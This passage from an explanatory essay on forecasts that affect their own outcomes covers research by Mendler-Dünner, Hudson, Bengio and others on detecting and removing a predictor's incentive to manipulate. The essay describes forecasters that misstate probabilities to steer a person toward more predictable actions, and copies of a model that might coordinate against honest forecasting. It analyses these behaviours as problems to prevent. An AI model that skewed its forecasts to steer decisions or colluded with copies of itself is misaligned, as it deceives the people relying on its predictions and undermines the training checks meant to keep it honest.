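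Mendler-Dünner and colleagues find that, besides random variation and rounding, a forecasting program more complex than the direct effect of x on the outcome can help identify the forecast's own effect. Suppose the outcome is a straight-line function of x plus b times the forecast. If the forecast is also a straight-line function of x, many values of b fit the records. If the forecast contains an x² term, any curve in the outcomes must come from the forecast, and the size of that curve reveals b. This works only if the direct effect of x is a straight line.

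Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on US Census income data, to which they added simulated effects of the forecast. They trained a second model on 200,000 records to predict outcomes from the data and the forecast together, then checked it on outcomes produced under a different program. When the original forecasts were a deterministic straight-line function of the data, the second model attributed everything to the forecast, and its error under the new program was larger than if it had been trained without the forecasts. When the original forecasts included even a little random noise, depended on squared terms, or were rounded, the second model did as well as one trained directly on the new program's outcomes.

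Random assignment is more dependable but can require many trials. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing for influence before anyone trains a predictor, by assigning each case a prediction of 0 or 1 with a coin toss and comparing the outcomes. If the outcome has probability a in one group and b in the other, they estimate the minimum size of each group as

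N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

for a test with a 5 percent risk of a false positive. For the register experiment with the auditor, where the chances of a run are 0.60 and 0.64, this gives about 1,130 towns per group. The earlier figure was about 2,300, because it required an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 1,130, the chance is only about one half.

In their simulations, 10 trials per group were enough to detect very large effects, but even 10,000 could not reliably detect very small ones. They also assume that the forecast affects all cases alike. If displaying a higher forecast made runs more likely in calm weeks and less likely by the same amount in troubled ones, the averages would match and the test would not detect the effect.

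### Competing against an exact copy

Hudson tries to cancel the effect term by making predictors compete. In the setting, a person must choose an action and asks for a forecast of what would follow from each option. Conditioning each forecast on a particular action removes one kind of influence, but a forecaster can still influence which action the person takes.

Hudson illustrates the problem with an example by Othman and Sandholm. A good outcome has probability 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under another. With the logarithmic scoring rule, an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.69 if the person takes the first action and −0.56 if she takes the second, because the second is easier to predict. The forecaster therefore does better by claiming that the first has only a 0.2 chance of a good outcome, so that the person chooses the second.

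In Hudson's scheme, two or more predictors forecast the same actions, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. If all are equally accurate, moving the person to a more predictable action raises every score by the same amount, so no predictor gains. Hudson proves that with a suitable rule for choosing the action, the person takes the best one in every equilibrium. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only this zero-sum kind can achieve this result.

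If the competitors are exact copies, the difference in their scores is always zero, so it may seem that they could learn nothing. Whether they do depends on what the training code holds fixed. Let s(q, y) be the first predictor's score for outcome y and s(r, y) the second's. The gradient of the expected difference is

Σ P(y) × ds(q, y)/dθ + Σ dP(y)/dθ × [s(q, y) − s(r, y)],

provided the code treats r as a constant. With exact copies the bracket is zero for every outcome, which removes the effect term and leaves the accuracy term whole. If the code lets r change along with q, the difference stays at zero for every choice of weights and so does its gradient, and training stops.

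An exact copy therefore helps only if the calculation holds the copy fixed when the first predictor changes, even though the copy would really change too. Holding it fixed has the same effect as a stop-gradient.

Hudson's experiments are consistent with this. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions, given eight background variables. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually took the action with the best forecast. Hudson made manipulation as easy as possible by letting the training gradient pass through the effect of the forecasts on that decision.

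Predictors trained without competition became the most accurate about the actions taken, partly by influencing which action was chosen. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept rising, whether the competitor was a fixed, exact copy of the predictor or a slightly different version made by randomly switching off some of its units.

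A second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Competing against an exact copy corrected them at about the same rate as removing the gradient through the decision. Competing against a slightly different version corrected them faster and further, a statistically significant improvement over removing the gradient. Hudson suggests that when two forecasts differ, the more accurate predictor gains if the person takes the action they disagree about, so training rewards correcting forecasts for neglected actions.

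The theorems assume that each predictor takes the others' forecasts as given. Two strategic copies that compare by function would see that their scores always cancel. They could gain nothing by agreeing to cause a bank run, but they would also have no reason to forecast honestly.

### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues design training to rule out the effect term. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and they forbid any update, or any choice among its saved versions, that depends on what deploying it would cause. One construction they suggest uses one loss to train the predictor to explain past data and another to train it to forecast the future from those explanations. A stop-gradient prevents the forecasting loss from altering the explanations.

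They also try to define the absence of such a reward mathematically, through symmetry. A consequence shuffle σ is a reversible rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. For example, it might swap heads and tails in every future coin toss. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such shuffle and every query that the shuffle turns into another valid query. A training process is consequence-invariant if shuffling both the old and the new predictor leaves the probability of an update the same. The posterior passes the test, because the data lie in the past and the shuffle preserves the prior. A newly initialized predictor almost certainly fails it, so Bengio and colleagues impose the condition on training and not on every predictor along the way.

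A reward for particular consequences breaks the symmetry. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but training favors the first because deploying it makes one future more likely than an equally probable alternative. After a shuffle that swaps those futures, the same training would have to favor the second. An invariant objective can't do this, since it gives shuffled predictors the same scores as before.

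The main example is a point that steps left or right along a line, where any released forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is self-fulfilling. The shuffle here swaps left and right around zero. An invariant predictor that gives a 0.6 chance of a step to the right at position 2 must therefore give 0.4 at position −2. It cannot steer the point toward position 3 from everywhere, because that would require forecasts above 0.5 at both positions.

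Bengio and colleagues note that a predictor could still steer toward zero, since zero is its own mirror image, and that the protection is limited by how many symmetries both apply to the event and can be expressed in the predictor's language. They do not analyze this second limit. The example also depends on a uniform prior over what the system will release.

A predictor can also pass the mirror test while making the walk more predictable. One that forecasts 3/4 to the right of zero, 1/4 to the left, and 1/2 at zero treats mirror images alike, and every forecast comes true, but it drives the point outward. Its expected penalty away from zero is 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for a predictor that always forecasts 1/2. An objective that rewarded low penalties on live outcomes would therefore favor it without favoring either direction. The explicit ban on rewards for consequences excludes that objective,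 but this one symmetry does not. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relation between the ban and the formal definition to future work and concede that the definition is hard to check from a predictor's behavior.

### What the finished predictor compares

Removing the effect term stops training from rewarding influence, but it does not determine how the finished predictor will behave once it has influence. In weeks when forecasts affect nothing, a program that reports its honest estimate and a program that searches for the best expected score return the same number. They receive the same penalty, so training on those weeks favors neither. Hudson lists both parts of this problem among the ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence: a model may learn to search for high-scoring answers, and behavior learned from historical data may carry over to a setting where the model can affect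 the outcome.

Comparing by register and comparing by function differ in the same way, but only if another machine's answer is linked to the predictor's own. Records from isolated predictors therefore cannot show which comparison a model has learned.

Asking a language model how it would play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy would provide weak evidence. The answer shows what the model writes when a text describes copies, and may repeat arguments from its training data, but it doesn't show whether the model's forecasts change when a copy's forecast is on display. A more direct test would blank A's display, run a copy at B whose display stays visible, and tell the predictor how depositors react. An honest predictor, or a strategic one that compares by register, would return 1/6, while a strategic one that compares by function would return 0.
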